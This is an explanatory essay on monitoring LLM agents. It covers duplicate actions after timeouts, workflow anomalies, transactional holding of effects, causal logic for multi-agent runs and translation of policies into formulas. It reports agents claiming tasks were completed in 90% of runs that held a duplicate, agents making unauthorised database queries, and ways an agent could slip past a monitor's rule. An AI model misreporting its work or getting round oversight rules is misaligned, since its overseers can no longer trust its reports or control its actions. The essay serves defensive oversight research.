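*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents cause such duplicates. It tested nine models in 25,930 runs on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. A program graded each run against a ledger of effects that the agents could not see. These are the main results for the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in runs where the fault occurred.

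| Fault | What the agent receives | What the service does | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost answer | timeout | acts at once | 0.5% |
| Late execution | timeout | acts 90 seconds after the request | 56% |
| Double delivery | success | acts twice | 74% |

After a timeout, these agents usually checked whether the effect existed before they tried again, which prevents a duplicate if only the response was lost. With late execution, the check finds nothing, the agent sends a second request, and then the first one also takes effect. Double delivery is harder for a monitor to detect, because the trace contains one successful call and no error.

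Li proves that checking cannot solve the problem of late execution if the possible delay has no known limit. Li compares a world in which the first request is permanently lost with one in which the service executes it δ seconds after the timeout. Suppose that an effect takes λ seconds to show up in a lookup, and that an agent always completes the task in the first world within T seconds, which it can do only by resending the request. If δ > T + λ, every lookup before the agent resends the request gives the same answer in both worlds, so the agent also resends it in the second world, and the service executes both requests. A monitor that reads the same lookups cannot distinguish the two worlds either.

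Waiting helps when the delay has a short, known limit. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds and a program waited 120 seconds before checking, every effect happened exactly once in 99% of runs. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour produced this result in only 84% of runs.

The better remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the client attaches to a request so that the service executes it at most once. When Li changed the tools so that every non-idempotent action accepted a key, the agents used keys in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. A temporal rule can prevent the second mistake:

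∀r ∀k ∀k′ G(refund(r, k) ∧ P refund(r, k′) → k = k′)

Here *r* identifies one intended refund, because two partial refunds on the same order need different keys. A gate can check the rule before the call runs because both keys are in the arguments, and a separate rule can require a key on every refund. This would probably work well, since none of the 432 retries that reused the original key in Li's late-execution runs produced a duplicate.

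The rule assumes that the service honours keys and that the client generates them sensibly. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, the key is a hash of the agent, the action, the arguments and a time interval. If a program recomputed this key for each attempt, a retry in the next interval would get a new one. According to the paper, checking before a retry leaves only "a small window" for duplicates when a service does not support keys. The window was large in Li's late-execution runs, but Li injected those faults, so the results don't show how common they are in practice.

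Agents duplicated actions less often when they had no lookup tool than when they had one and trusted it too much. Among the strongest models, the duplicate rate was 13% for actions the agent could not look up, and 28% to 31% for non-idempotent actions it could. Without a lookup, the agents mostly asked a human operator, who always knew the truth in the simulation. The agents' own reports were of little use for detecting duplicates, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had one.

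### Eight ways for successful calls to go wrong

Duplicates are one of eight anomalies listed in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026). The paper's model of a run records what happened in the world separately from what the software running the agent observed. After a timeout, the payment either happened or did not, and "unknown" describes only what the software observed. I illustrate the anomalies partly with the shop.

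| Anomaly | Example | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | a retry pays the customer twice | a stable identifier for each operation |
| Missing effect | the agent closes the case after a timeout, but the refund never happened | a reliable answer about the outcome |
| Orphaned compensation | the agent reverses a payment without knowing whether it happened | the same answer, before the reversal |
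| Residue | a trip falls through, but the non-refundable flight stays booked | a working cancellation, or a way to hold the booking |
| Premature effect | an offer letter goes out before management rejects the hire | a preview or a provisional hold |
| Contaminated speculation | invitations name a room whose reservation the agent later cancels | a record of what depends on what |
| Conflicting effects | two agents publish incompatible versions of a file | coordination at the shared file |
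| Phantom compensation | the agent withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it | control over who sees the offer, and when |

A temporal monitor can help with some of these. The premature letter breaks an ordinary precedence rule, and the orphaned compensation breaks

∀p G(reverse(p) → P confirmed(p))

provided that the labelling makes *confirmed(p)* true only when the tool has reported success. Such a rule stops the agent from acting on a guess. But it cannot supply the missing answer, so the case may stay open indefinitely.

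Trofimov and Novikov's example of residue shows that a correct verdict may achieve little. An agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel, and both calls succeed. It then cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. A gate that handled one call at a time and kept a running total would have blocked the hotel booking, but the customer would still be left with a useless flight. The agent needed both prices before it booked anything, which is possible only if the tools offer quotes.

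Trofimov and Novikov identify four points at which no software above the tools can give a general guarantee, however it is built:

- After an unclear outcome, every way of finishing carries a risk. Retrying may duplicate the effect, carrying on may leave it missing, reversing it may create an orphaned compensation, and giving up may leave residue.
- If two irreversible effects conflict and their order matters, there is no general way to repair the result. Something has to put them in order beforehand.
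- Once an outsider has reacted to an effect, withdrawing the effect does not withdraw the reaction.
- Irreversible effects on different tools cannot happen as a single step unless the tools cooperate, because a crash may come between them.

They derive these limits informally from their definitions and leave formal proofs to future work. Li's proof covers an important case of the first.

### What tools declare about themselves

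A monitor could handle these cases better if tools declared how they behave. MCP, the open standard for agents' tools, lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with the outside world. Trofimov and Novikov collected the hints for 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set all four hints on every one, so the figures that exclude it better represent other developers.

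| Share of tools with | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| at least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| all four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| a meaningful "destructive" hint | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| a declaration that the tool is destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The third row is so low because the "destructive" hint has no meaning for a tool that only reads. For most tools that change something, these hints would probably not be enough to replace the keyword lists that Kekatos and colleagues used for labelling.

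The census covers only the 4,838 remote servers that returned tools, about half of those contacted, and leaves out servers that run on the user's own computer. Trofimov and Novikov called none of the tools, so they measured what developers declare, not whether the declarations are true. Even an accurate hint that repeating a call is harmless would not be enough for a safe retry, because the hint does not include an idempotency key. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the hints do not fully express any of the capabilities in the right-hand column of their catalogue. MCP's November 2025 revision added experimental "tasks", which let a client check later whether an operation has finished. But the client can lose the task's identifier just as it can lose the response to a payment request.

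### How Cordon holds effects back

Cordon, the system whose creators described monitors as seeing only a projection of each run, delays effects until it can examine the whole task. Chen and colleagues borrow the idea from databases, where a transaction either takes effect completely or leaves no trace. Their main example is an agent that investigates a service failure. It reads logs that happen to contain an API key (a kind of password for programs), summarises them, writes a note and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Cordon handles such a task as follows:

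1. It intercepts each tool call before it runs and assigns it to the task's transaction. If a tool cannot describe its effects, Cordon rejects the call or records it as outside its control.
2. It applies file changes to a shadow copy. The agent sees its own changes when it reads the files again, but nobody else does.
3. It places outgoing actions, such as the Slack message, in an outbox together with their destination, content and idempotency key.
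4. It gives every result an identifier and records which later results, file changes and messages depend on it.
5. It checks the transaction as a whole against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's policy.
6. If the check succeeds, Cordon copies the file changes into the real workspace and releases the messages. If the check fails, it discards both. Some actions also wait for a person's approval.

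In the example, the record links the log to the summary and the summary to the message, so Cordon can hold back the message even if the summary has reworded the secret. Without this record, a temporal rule could forbid every message after the agent reads a secret, but it would also block unrelated messages. Cordon's extra precision comes from the record of dependencies, which a temporal monitor could also use as a source of propositions.

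Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent. Without protection, the agent completed a forbidden effect in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 before the effect, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26, whereas Cordon stopped all 45. The 14 is a total across nine kinds of defence, each tested on five workflows, so a company that combined several might stop more. Chen and colleagues also designed the workflows themselves, around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for.

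Including the wait for approvals, the average task with Cordon took 31.4 seconds when a person approved every risky action and 23.6 seconds when the person rejected them, compared with 25.6 seconds without Cordon. Excluding that wait, Cordon reduced the average time by about a quarter. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the saving to stopping forbidden runs early, so harmless tasks would not benefit in the same way. On parts of two ordinary benchmarks, Cordon left the success rate almost unchanged (87.5% to 90.0% on τ-bench, and 100% with and without Cordon on Terminal-Bench). Success rates don't measure how many unnecessary approval requests a user would have to answer.

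In 15 trials, Cordon undid the local changes from a failed step in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue every time. In some trials, ordinary version-control commands left files behind or failed to restore permissions.

Cordon cannot undo a message after releasing it. If it crashes while sending a message, it resends it only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed, and otherwise leaves the case for a person. It also cannot hold back effects it does not observe. In run C, where the `refund` tool sends the customer's address to an outside company, Cordon could keep the refund request in the outbox, but the tool would send the address as soon as Cordon released the request.

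An agent cannot postpone some effects because it needs the response. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an agent negotiating a price must make an offer to learn the other side's reaction. According to them, Cordon handles residue and partly handles duplicated effects, orphaned compensation and premature effects. None of the systems they reviewed covers all eight anomalies.

### Several agents and the order of events

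When several agents work at once, their events have no single natural order. Each agent has its own sequence of events, and a message links the sender's sequence to the receiver's. A central log puts all the events in one sequence, often by the time each was recorded, so it can place an event before a decision even though the agent making the decision did not yet know about the event.

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) defines a logic for this situation. An event *e* is in the causal past of an event *f* if a chain of steps leads from *e* to *f*. Each step goes either from an event to the same agent's next event or from the sending of a message to its receipt. Suppose the shop has one agent for approvals and another for refunds.

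| Time | Approval agent | Refund agent | Approval agent's events known to the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | approves order 1 | | 0 |
| 10:01 | sends "approved" | | 0 |
| 10:02 | | refunds order 1 | 0 |
| 10:03 | | receives "approved" | 2 |

On the combined log, G(refund → P approve) is true, because the approval came at 10:00 and the refund at 10:02. But the refund agent did not know about the approval and would have paid even if the approval agent had refused. In Bollig's logic, P_A(φ) means that φ held at some event of agent A in the causal past of the current event. P_Approval(*approved*) is false at 10:02 and becomes true at 10:03, so a gate that checks it would delay the refund by a minute.

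In Bollig's own example, by contrast, one agent tests a change to a program and another decides whether to merge it. The tests first pass, and the second agent receives this result. A later test fails, but the second agent decides before the message about the failure arrives. A monitor that read the combined log would flag the merge, but the causal condition allows it because the second agent could not have known about the failure. If a company wants no merge until all tests have finished, the agents have to wait for one another, and Bollig says the logic does not replace such waiting.

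The last column of the table shows how the monitor works. Each agent keeps a vector clock, a list of how many of each agent's events it has information about. It attaches this list to each message, along with the latest truth values and variables that the formulas need. The receiver copies the sender's entries for any agent with a higher count in the sender's list. Bollig proves that each agent computes the correct truth value this way without a central log, and a proof assistant has checked the proof. With four agents, the monitor took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 KB to each message. In a test with 32 agents, it added 17 KB.

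To connect an approval with the right order, the refund agent could check

@Approval.order = order ∧ @Approval(status ≠ withdrawn S status = approved)

where @Approval refers to the approval agent's latest event that the refund agent knows about. The second half also lets the approval agent withdraw an approval. However, if the approval agent has already moved on to order 2 and the refund agent knows it, the first half is false for order 1, and the gate blocks a refund that had approval. The designer can avoid this by having the approval agent keep a list of approved orders and checking whether the list contains the current one.

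The logic counts only information sent in the monitored messages. If the refund agent reads the approval in the shop's database, the condition stays false even though the agent has read it. When the message arrives, the condition becomes true even if the language model ignores it.

Causal information does not prevent two agents from acting independently on the same thing. If two agents each refund order 1 before hearing from the other, each agent's history contains one refund, so both histories satisfy the rule "refund each order at most once". This is the conflict in Trofimov and Novikov's catalogue. The payment service is the place to prevent it because it handles both requests.

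### After the session

An LTLf monitor gives its final verdict at the end of the trace, but some effects come later. A request that timed out may still arrive. In Li's test with delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour covered only 82% of them, so a monitor that closed its trace an hour after the timeout would have missed the rest.

Scheduled jobs cause a similar problem. Suppose the agent schedules a job to refund every returned order at midnight. The session's trace contains a call to `schedule` but no refund, so "no refund before approval" holds vacuously. The shop could require approval for the job itself, but a manager who approves it at five o'clock cannot know which orders customers will return that evening. It would be better to send the job's refunds through the same gate at midnight, with approvals from earlier sessions in the gate's history, which requires a log that continues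 across sessions.

A monitor can also raise a false alarm when the trace ends before an effect occurs. If the agent schedules a refund's confirmation email for the next morning, the rule "every refund is later confirmed" fails when the session ends, although the customer will get the email. Counting the scheduling as a confirmation removes the alarm, but the session then passes even if the email is never sent.

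A published software package is harder to track because other people install it on computers that the publisher's trace does not cover. A gate can block the call that publishes the package. Deleting the package after publication prevents new downloads but does not remove copies already installed.

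## Translation tests: which parts of a written rule the formula loses

A monitor needs formulas, but companies write their rules in English, so somebody has to translate them. If the translation is wrong, the monitor still enforces it. In robot experiments by Yang, Raman and colleagues, mistranslated constraints led agents to break rules and fail tasks. Those constraints were single sentences about household objects, whereas a customer-service policy can run to hundreds of lines.

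### From a sentence to a formula

In ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues divide the translation between a language model and an ordinary program. For the shop's rule "no refund before approval", it would go as follows:

1. The language model writes a formula with placeholders, ¬A W B, where A stands for "refund" and B for "approval".
2. The program binds each placeholder to a predicate from ContrAgent's fixed table. A becomes Call(refund), and B might become Call(approve).
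3. ContrAgent translates the formula back into English, and a person reviews it.
4. A solver checks whether the agent can satisfy each contract and whether all the contracts can hold together.

The fixed table prevents the language model from inventing a predicate that the monitor cannot compute. But the binding in step 2 still determines much of the formula's meaning. For example, "approval" could plausibly be bound to Call(approve) or to OutHas(approve, "approved"). The temporal structure is the same either way, but only Call(approve) counts a request that the tool denied.

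Anand and colleagues use three language models to build MENTOR's rules. The translator writes the formulas from the company's manual and the list of tools. The evaluator uses the manual to write test traces and labels each one compliant or non-compliant. An ordinary program then runs the formulas on these traces and reports every disagreement. The translator can correct a formula or dispute a label by citing the manual. The third model, the orchestrator, resolves any remaining disagreements. The loop ends when the formulas and labels agree or after a fixed number of rounds.

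Because the test traces come from the manual, they can expose a rule that the translator left out. For example, the first two travel rules permit an agent that checks the distance and stops. If the evaluator writes that trace and labels it non-compliant, the program reports a disagreement because the formulas accept it, and the translator learns that a rule is missing. But the loop can end in agreement without the rule if the evaluator never thinks of an agent that stops early. Anand and colleagues say that agreement does not prove that the formulas capture every requirement.

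### Agent-C's test of model-written rules

Kamath and colleagues normally write Agent-C's rules by hand, but they also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a set for the retail tasks. The prompt contained the policy, the tool descriptions, a complete example rule for cancelling an order, and a list of the available queries to the shop's data. They also told the model that every tool that changes the database needs an earlier call to `action_confirmed`, a tool they had added themselves, so they had already made some of the hardest decisions for it.

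With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the model-written and hand-written rules both gave 100% conformance and 42.11% utility on the ordinary retail tasks. Kamath and colleagues conclude that language models can translate policies effectively and make the system easier to adopt.

Kamath and colleagues do not state which set of rules they used to score conformance, so the 100% score has the same weakness as in their main tests. The equal utility shows only that the model-written rules did not get in the agent's way more than the others did. It is weak evidence that they were strict enough, because ordinary customers seldom ask for things that only a stricter rule would forbid, and the test left out the adversarial tasks, in which customers do ask for them.

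Kamath and colleagues print both versions of one rule, for the tool that opens a customer's profile. With shortened names, the hand-written rule for identification by email is

Before(get_user_details(u), True, find_user_by_email(email), output ≠ "user not found" ∧ u = output)

The condition u = output ensures that the agent opens the profile of the customer it has identified. The corresponding clause by the language model has a wildcard in place of u:

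Before(get_user_details(*), True, find_user_by_email(email), output ≠ "user not found")

After identifying Sophia, the agent could open Ethan's profile without violating this clause, though another clause might prevent that. Kamath and colleagues describe both versions as correct and say the model-written one is longer because it adds checks that the rules for other tools already cover.

The additional checks are weaker than they look. They concern six tools, such as those for cancelling an order or changing its address, and require the agent to look up the customer's profile before using them. But the model joined the six requirements with "or":

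Before(cancel, …) ∨ Before(change_address, …) ∨ … ∨ Before(exchange, …)

Each Before rule is vacuously true if the agent never calls the rule's first tool, so the whole disjunction is true in every session that leaves at least one of the six tools unused, which must be nearly all of them. The requirements would have to be joined with "and" to restrict anything in practice. The mistake is easy to make because English uses "or" here. "Look up the profile before cancelling or exchanging an order" means that both actions need the lookup.

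### A refund to somebody else's gift card

Hand-written formulas can also lose part of a rule. The retail policy says that a refund must go to "the original payment method, or an existing gift card". Kamath and colleagues translate this into a precondition for the tool that handles returns:

payment_method_same(order, payment) ∨ contains(payment, "gift_card")

They call it "a faithful formal translation". The first half queries the shop's data, but the second half only tests whether the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card".

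Suppose that Sophia returns a laptop that she bought with a credit card.

| Refund goes to | What the shop presumably wants | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia's credit card | allow | true |
| Sophia's PayPal account | block | false |
| Sophia's gift card | allow | true |
| Ethan's gift card | block | true |
| "gift_card_0", which does not exist | block | true |

The last two rows have different causes. The word "existing" is in the policy, but nothing in the formula corresponds to it. The policy sentence doesn't require the card to belong to the customer. Kamath and colleagues add that requirement when they explain the policy, by referring to a gift card in the user's account. Most readers would add it too, without noticing.

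Agent-C's other rules do not obviously close the gap. The rules about ownership connect the order to the identified customer, but they say nothing about the card. A suitable query does exist. `payment_method_works` is true if the customer who placed the order has the payment method and it is usable. However, the prompt for the model-written rules reserves it for exchanges and for changes to the items in a pending order. With this query, the second half of the formula could be

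contains(payment, "gift_card") ∧ payment_method_works(order, payment)

The return tool may also reject a card that is not on the customer's account. Reddy and colleagues found that the retail tools in the successor benchmark reject many forbidden requests themselves. If the return tool does check the card, no refund in the tests would go to the wrong one, but a shop that used the same formula with a tool that lacked this check would not be protected. The gap is therefore a weakness in the printed formula and does not show that any agent misdirected a refund.

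The first half contains a smaller discrepancy. The policy refers to the *original* payment method, but according to its description, `payment_method_same` compares the proposed method with the *last* one on the order. These are usually the same, but the shop lets customers change the payment method of a pending order, so they could differ if Sophia switched from her credit card to PayPal before delivery. Somebody has to decide which one should receive the refund, and a reviewer who sees only the formula would not know this, because the choice is hidden inside the query.

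### Coverage and faithfulness

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, distinguish two checks that a translated policy should pass. Their system, FORGE, uses rules in Datalog, a database language that derives new facts from recorded ones. One of its rules is

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

which blocks an action if it sends something outside the organisation, untrusted input has influenced it, and it carries sensitive data. Datalog has no temporal operators. FORGE therefore records which earlier events each event may depend on, and its rules refer to these dependencies.

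A user can write the rules directly or have a language model translate them from English. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the translation has no formal guarantee and recommend checking it for coverage and faithfulness before use. If R is the set of written requirements and F the set of formal rules, the checks are roughly

coverage: for every r in R, some f in F represents r

faithfulness: for every f in F, some r in R justifies f

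Back-translation can show a reviewer that a formula differs in meaning from the policy, but if the translator skipped a sentence, there is no formula to translate back. The reviewer reads a list of correct rules and has no particular reason to suspect that one is missing. To find the omission, someone has to go through the policy and look for the formula that matches each sentence.

The refund rule would pass both checks if the reviewer took them literally. A formal rule represents the requirement, and the policy justifies that rule because it forbids every refund the rule forbids. But the policy also forbids refunds that the rule allows. A useful check therefore also has to test whether the rule forbids everything the policy forbids.

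Even a careful comparison of this kind can miss a requirement that has no clause of its own. A reviewer who goes through the policy clause by clause should find the missing condition from the word "existing", but will find no separate clause about the customer's ownership of the card.

| What went wrong | Back-translation | Clause-by-clause coverage | Test traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula has the wrong condition | can find it | may miss it, since a formula exists | find it if a trace depends on the condition |
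| A sentence has no formula | cannot find it | can find it | find it if a trace breaks the sentence |
| Nobody wrote the constraint down | cannot find it | cannot find it | find it if the tester thinks of the case |

Reviewers also have to read the rules together. One of FORGE's airline rules blocks a cancellation when the customer says the booking was a mistake, the agent has retrieved the reservation, and no other ground for cancelling applies. This rule does not block the cancellation if the agent has not retrieved the reservation, but a separate rule in FORGE's policy requires the agent to retrieve it first. Without that second rule, every remaining rule could still be a correct translation of its sentence, but an agent could avoid the block by never retrieving the reservation.

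Mistranslating exceptions can also make a rule too strict or too loose. In the same policy, a customer may cancel if the ticket is in business class, the airline cancelled the flight, the booking is less than 24 hours old, or insurance covers the reason. The translated rule will block legitimate cancellations if the translator forgets one of these grounds, and will allow too many if the translator writes "has insurance" without requiring that the insurance cover the reason.

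### Constraints that readers supply for themselves

"Refunds require approval" is a complete instruction for an employee, who will assume that the approval must be for this refund, that a refusal does not count, and that last year's approval has expired. For a monitor, each assumption must be written as a formula. The next table gives a formula for each common kind of assumption, using the shop's rules where possible.

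| What the reader assumes | Formula |
|---|---|
| Same object: the approval is for this order | ∀x G(refund(x) → P approve(x)) |
| Success: the request for approval was granted | ∀x G(refund(x) → P granted(x)) |
| Expiry: the approval is recent | ∀x G(refund(x) → P≤24h approve(x)) |
| Single use: one approval covers one refund | ∀x G(refund(x) → Y(¬refund(x) S approve(x))) |
| Authority: a manager gave the approval | ∀x G(refund(x) → ∃m P(approve(x, m) ∧ manager(m))) |
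| Scope: identification comes before "any task" | G(call ∧ ¬identify → P identified) |
| Duty to finish: the customer gets what is due | ∀x G(owed(x) → F refunded(x)) |

In the fourth row, Y φ means that there was a previous step and φ held there. The formula requires an approval of the same order before each refund, with no other refund of that order in between. With a plain P, one approval would cover any number of refunds.

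**Same object.** The systems' published examples often lose the requirement that a confirmation refer to the same object as the action it permits. In FORGE's airline policy, the agent may book a flight only after the customer has confirmed. The confirmation can be anywhere in the earlier messages, and Palumbo and colleagues state that the rule does not tie it to the latest turn or to a particular reservation. If a customer says "yes" to a change of seat, the agent can later book an unrelated flight without asking. Agent-C's confirmation rule specifies which action and which order the confirmation covers, but it relies on the agent to report the confirmation, while FORGE reads the customer's own messages. A shop would want a rule that specifies the action and the order and also checks the customer's messages.

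Xiao and colleagues' refund example also leaves out the object. ContrAgent has a predicate for matching the account, but the example's guarantee does not use it. This omission matters because people copy examples, although Xiao and colleagues acknowledge it and mean the example only to illustrate the logic.

A formula that drops the object can make a monitor too strict as well as too lenient. Anand and colleagues point out that if MENTOR ignored the route in its travel rules, a short distance on one route would prohibit flights on every route.

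A formula can lose the requirement that a step succeeded. In one of FORGE's demonstrations, an agent may share project data with an outside client only after a vice president has approved. The rule checks whether the approval tool returned a result containing the string "approved", so "not approved" would also satisfy it. According to Palumbo and colleagues, a refusal leaves no signal in the record, so the rule works with the present tool. It would fail if someone changed the tool to report refusals as "not approved".

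A written policy may not specify when an approval expires, so the translator has to ask or guess. Palumbo and colleagues say that Datalog rules have to track timestamps manually, and suggest adding operators like those of MFOTL.

An approval can also expire because something changed. FORGE's rules let a coding assistant push code to a shared repository only if a security scan has passed since the last edit, as in the stricter rule about tests before a commit.

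**Authority and the extent of an approval.** Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on MALADE, a system in which five specialised agents assess whether a drug is associated with a medical outcome. An agent needs a supervisor's approval to query the US Food and Drug Administration's drug-label database, and the user must have the right role. Palumbo and colleagues required a separate approval for every new agent session, though "approval" could reasonably mean one approval for the whole investigation.

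In 15 trials without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries. With FORGE they made none, and FORGE blocked 40 attempts, because each delegation from one agent to another started a new session without an approval. The agents reached the correct answer in all 15 trials both with and without FORGE, and the average time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds with it. A policy with one approval per investigation would probably have blocked fewer calls, but the rule's English wording does not specify which policy is right.

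**Scope.** The retail policy requires identification before "any task". Agent-C expresses this with separate rules for individual tools, so if the shop adds a tool without writing a rule for it, the agent can use that tool for an unidentified customer. The formula in the table covers every call except the identification itself, including calls to new tools. But it is too strict if read literally, because it would also stop the agent from transferring an unidentified customer to a human.

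MENTOR's third travel formula, F(booked), requires a confirmed booking, which adds the assumption that a booking is always possible. If every train and flight is full, an employee would report this and stop, and no manager would call that a violation, but F(booked) would still be false at the end of the session. The formula should also accept a report that nothing is available, for example F(booked ∨ reported_unavailable).

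### What task results show about a translation

To measure whether a translation is right, researchers would need a correct formal policy to compare it with. Most documents don't have one, so researchers often report how well agents perform when the translated rules are enforced. Palumbo and colleagues did this on τ²-bench with policies they had translated into Datalog. They used three models from late 2025 and early 2026 and ran every task four times. These are the average success rates, first without FORGE and then with it.

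| Agent | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% → 86.0% | 88.4% → 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% → 77.5% | 82.9% → 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% → 81.0% | 87.5% → 87.3% |
| All | 74.7% → 81.5% | 86.3% → 87.4% |

The translated rules probably forbid little that the airline or shop permits, because success rose on average and would have fallen if they forbade much. Gemini is a possible exception. The share of airline tasks it completed in all four attempts fell from 76% to 68%, but this is a difference of only four tasks out of 50 and may be chance.

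The results are much weaker evidence about missing rules, because a rule that nobody formalized never blocks anything. The test had 492 combinations of task and model. FORGE blocked at least one action in 105 of them, and nearly all the improvement came from these. In the other 387, it allowed every action. The agents may have followed the whole policy, or the formal rules may have been incomplete. One could learn more by checking the failed runs in which FORGE blocked nothing for violations of written rules that nobody had formalized.

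Another experiment by Palumbo and colleagues shows how much the choice of formalisation matters. They enforced two policies against prompt injection, using the same system, agent (GPT-4o) and AgentDojo tasks for both. The first policy forbids consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted text. The second checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target comes from an acceptable source. In all three conditions below, the agent saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results.

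| Policy | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| No consequential action after untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.3% |
| Check the request and the source of the target | 62.5% | 0.2% |

Both policies are reasonable translations of "do not let untrusted text direct the agent". They stopped almost the same share of attacks, but the agent completed nearly twice as many harmless tasks under the second policy.

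### Errors that people make

Human review is the usual remedy for errors in machine translation, but people also find temporal logic difficult. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Little Tricky Logic*, using three written surveys and a round of think-aloud interviews. They asked learners and researchers to translate English into LTL, to translate LTL into English, and to decide whether particular traces satisfied a formula. Researchers in formal methods and robotics made errors similar to the learners'. Translating English into LTL, which anyone writing a monitor has to do, was the most common source of errors.

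One of the errors they describe is leaving out an outer "always". For the shop this would give

refund → P approve

without the G. The formula then applies only to the first step of the session. If the agent begins by looking up the customer, the formula is true whatever happens later. Another is misunderstanding what "until" requires.

Published formulas contain similar slips, such as the wrong last term in De Giacomo and colleagues' booking rule and the strong until in Yang and colleagues' rule about the pie. A trace of two or three steps is enough to reveal either slip, though both formulas look right at first reading.

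### Catching what the translation loses

Translating a formula back into English works best if the English is literal. A reviewer who reads "the payment identifier contains the text 'gift_card'" will wonder about stolen and invented cards. A fluent paraphrase such as "the refund goes to a gift card" makes the problem harder to notice, and a language model that has seen the original policy might even restore the word "existing", which the formula dropped. A program with fixed sentence templates would write clumsier English but be safer. Greenman and colleagues found that errors were most common when people wrote formulas, which offers some support for having people read them instead.

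Test traces can go further, and the kinds of assumption in the table above suggest which ones to write. The tester starts with a compliant session, in which a manager approves order 1 and the agent refunds it, and then changes one fact at a time:

- the agent refunds order 2 instead
- the manager refuses
- the approval is a week old
- the agent pays the refund twice
- a colleague without authority approves
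- the agent uses a newly added tool to pay
- the agent stops before paying

Someone who knows the shop can say in a few minutes, without reading any logic, which of these should count as violations. A program then compares those answers with the monitor's verdicts. This does not guarantee completeness, but it is much easier than deciding directly whether anything is missing. In Soteria's evaluation, He and colleagues likewise found wrong and missing rules when they audited what the agents had done.

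Rule writers can also avoid part of the translation by writing rules directly over the tools and their typed arguments. Someone writing a condition on the `payment` argument is more likely to ask whose card it may be than someone translating a sentence about gift cards. Better still, the shop could change `refund` so that it accepts only "original method" or "gift card" and looks up the customer's card itself. The agent would then have no way to name Ethan's card, and the rule would need no formula. The disadvantage is that the shop must then keep its policy document for employees consistent with a separate set of rules for its agents.

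When no FORGE rule allows or denies an action, the operator's default setting determines whether it goes through. If the default is to allow, an action that a missing rule should have stopped goes through unnoticed. Blocking by default makes many omissions visible, because a missing permission stops legitimate work and somebody complains, though customers are inconvenienced in the meantime. It doesn't help when a rule that allows something is missing a condition, as the gift card rule is.

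Some sentences cannot be translated into a formula, and it is better to list them than to force them into one. Xiao and colleagues said which kind of τ²-bench rule they had left out. Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, gives some of these sentences to a language model. In one demonstration, a manager asked an assistant whether an employee, Alex, was free for a meeting. The assistant was allowed to give times but no reasons. Its first draft mentioned doctor's appointments, a dinner with Alex's parents and stress about a failed client pitch. A language model classified these as reasons, so FORGE blocked the draft. FORGE allowed the second draft, which gave only the times.

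Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that such a check can fail, that a failure here would breach privacy, and that they do not know how often the check would fail under attack. A company that reports its agent's compliance rate could therefore state which sentences of its policy the monitor checks with formulas, which it leaves to a language model, and which go unchecked.
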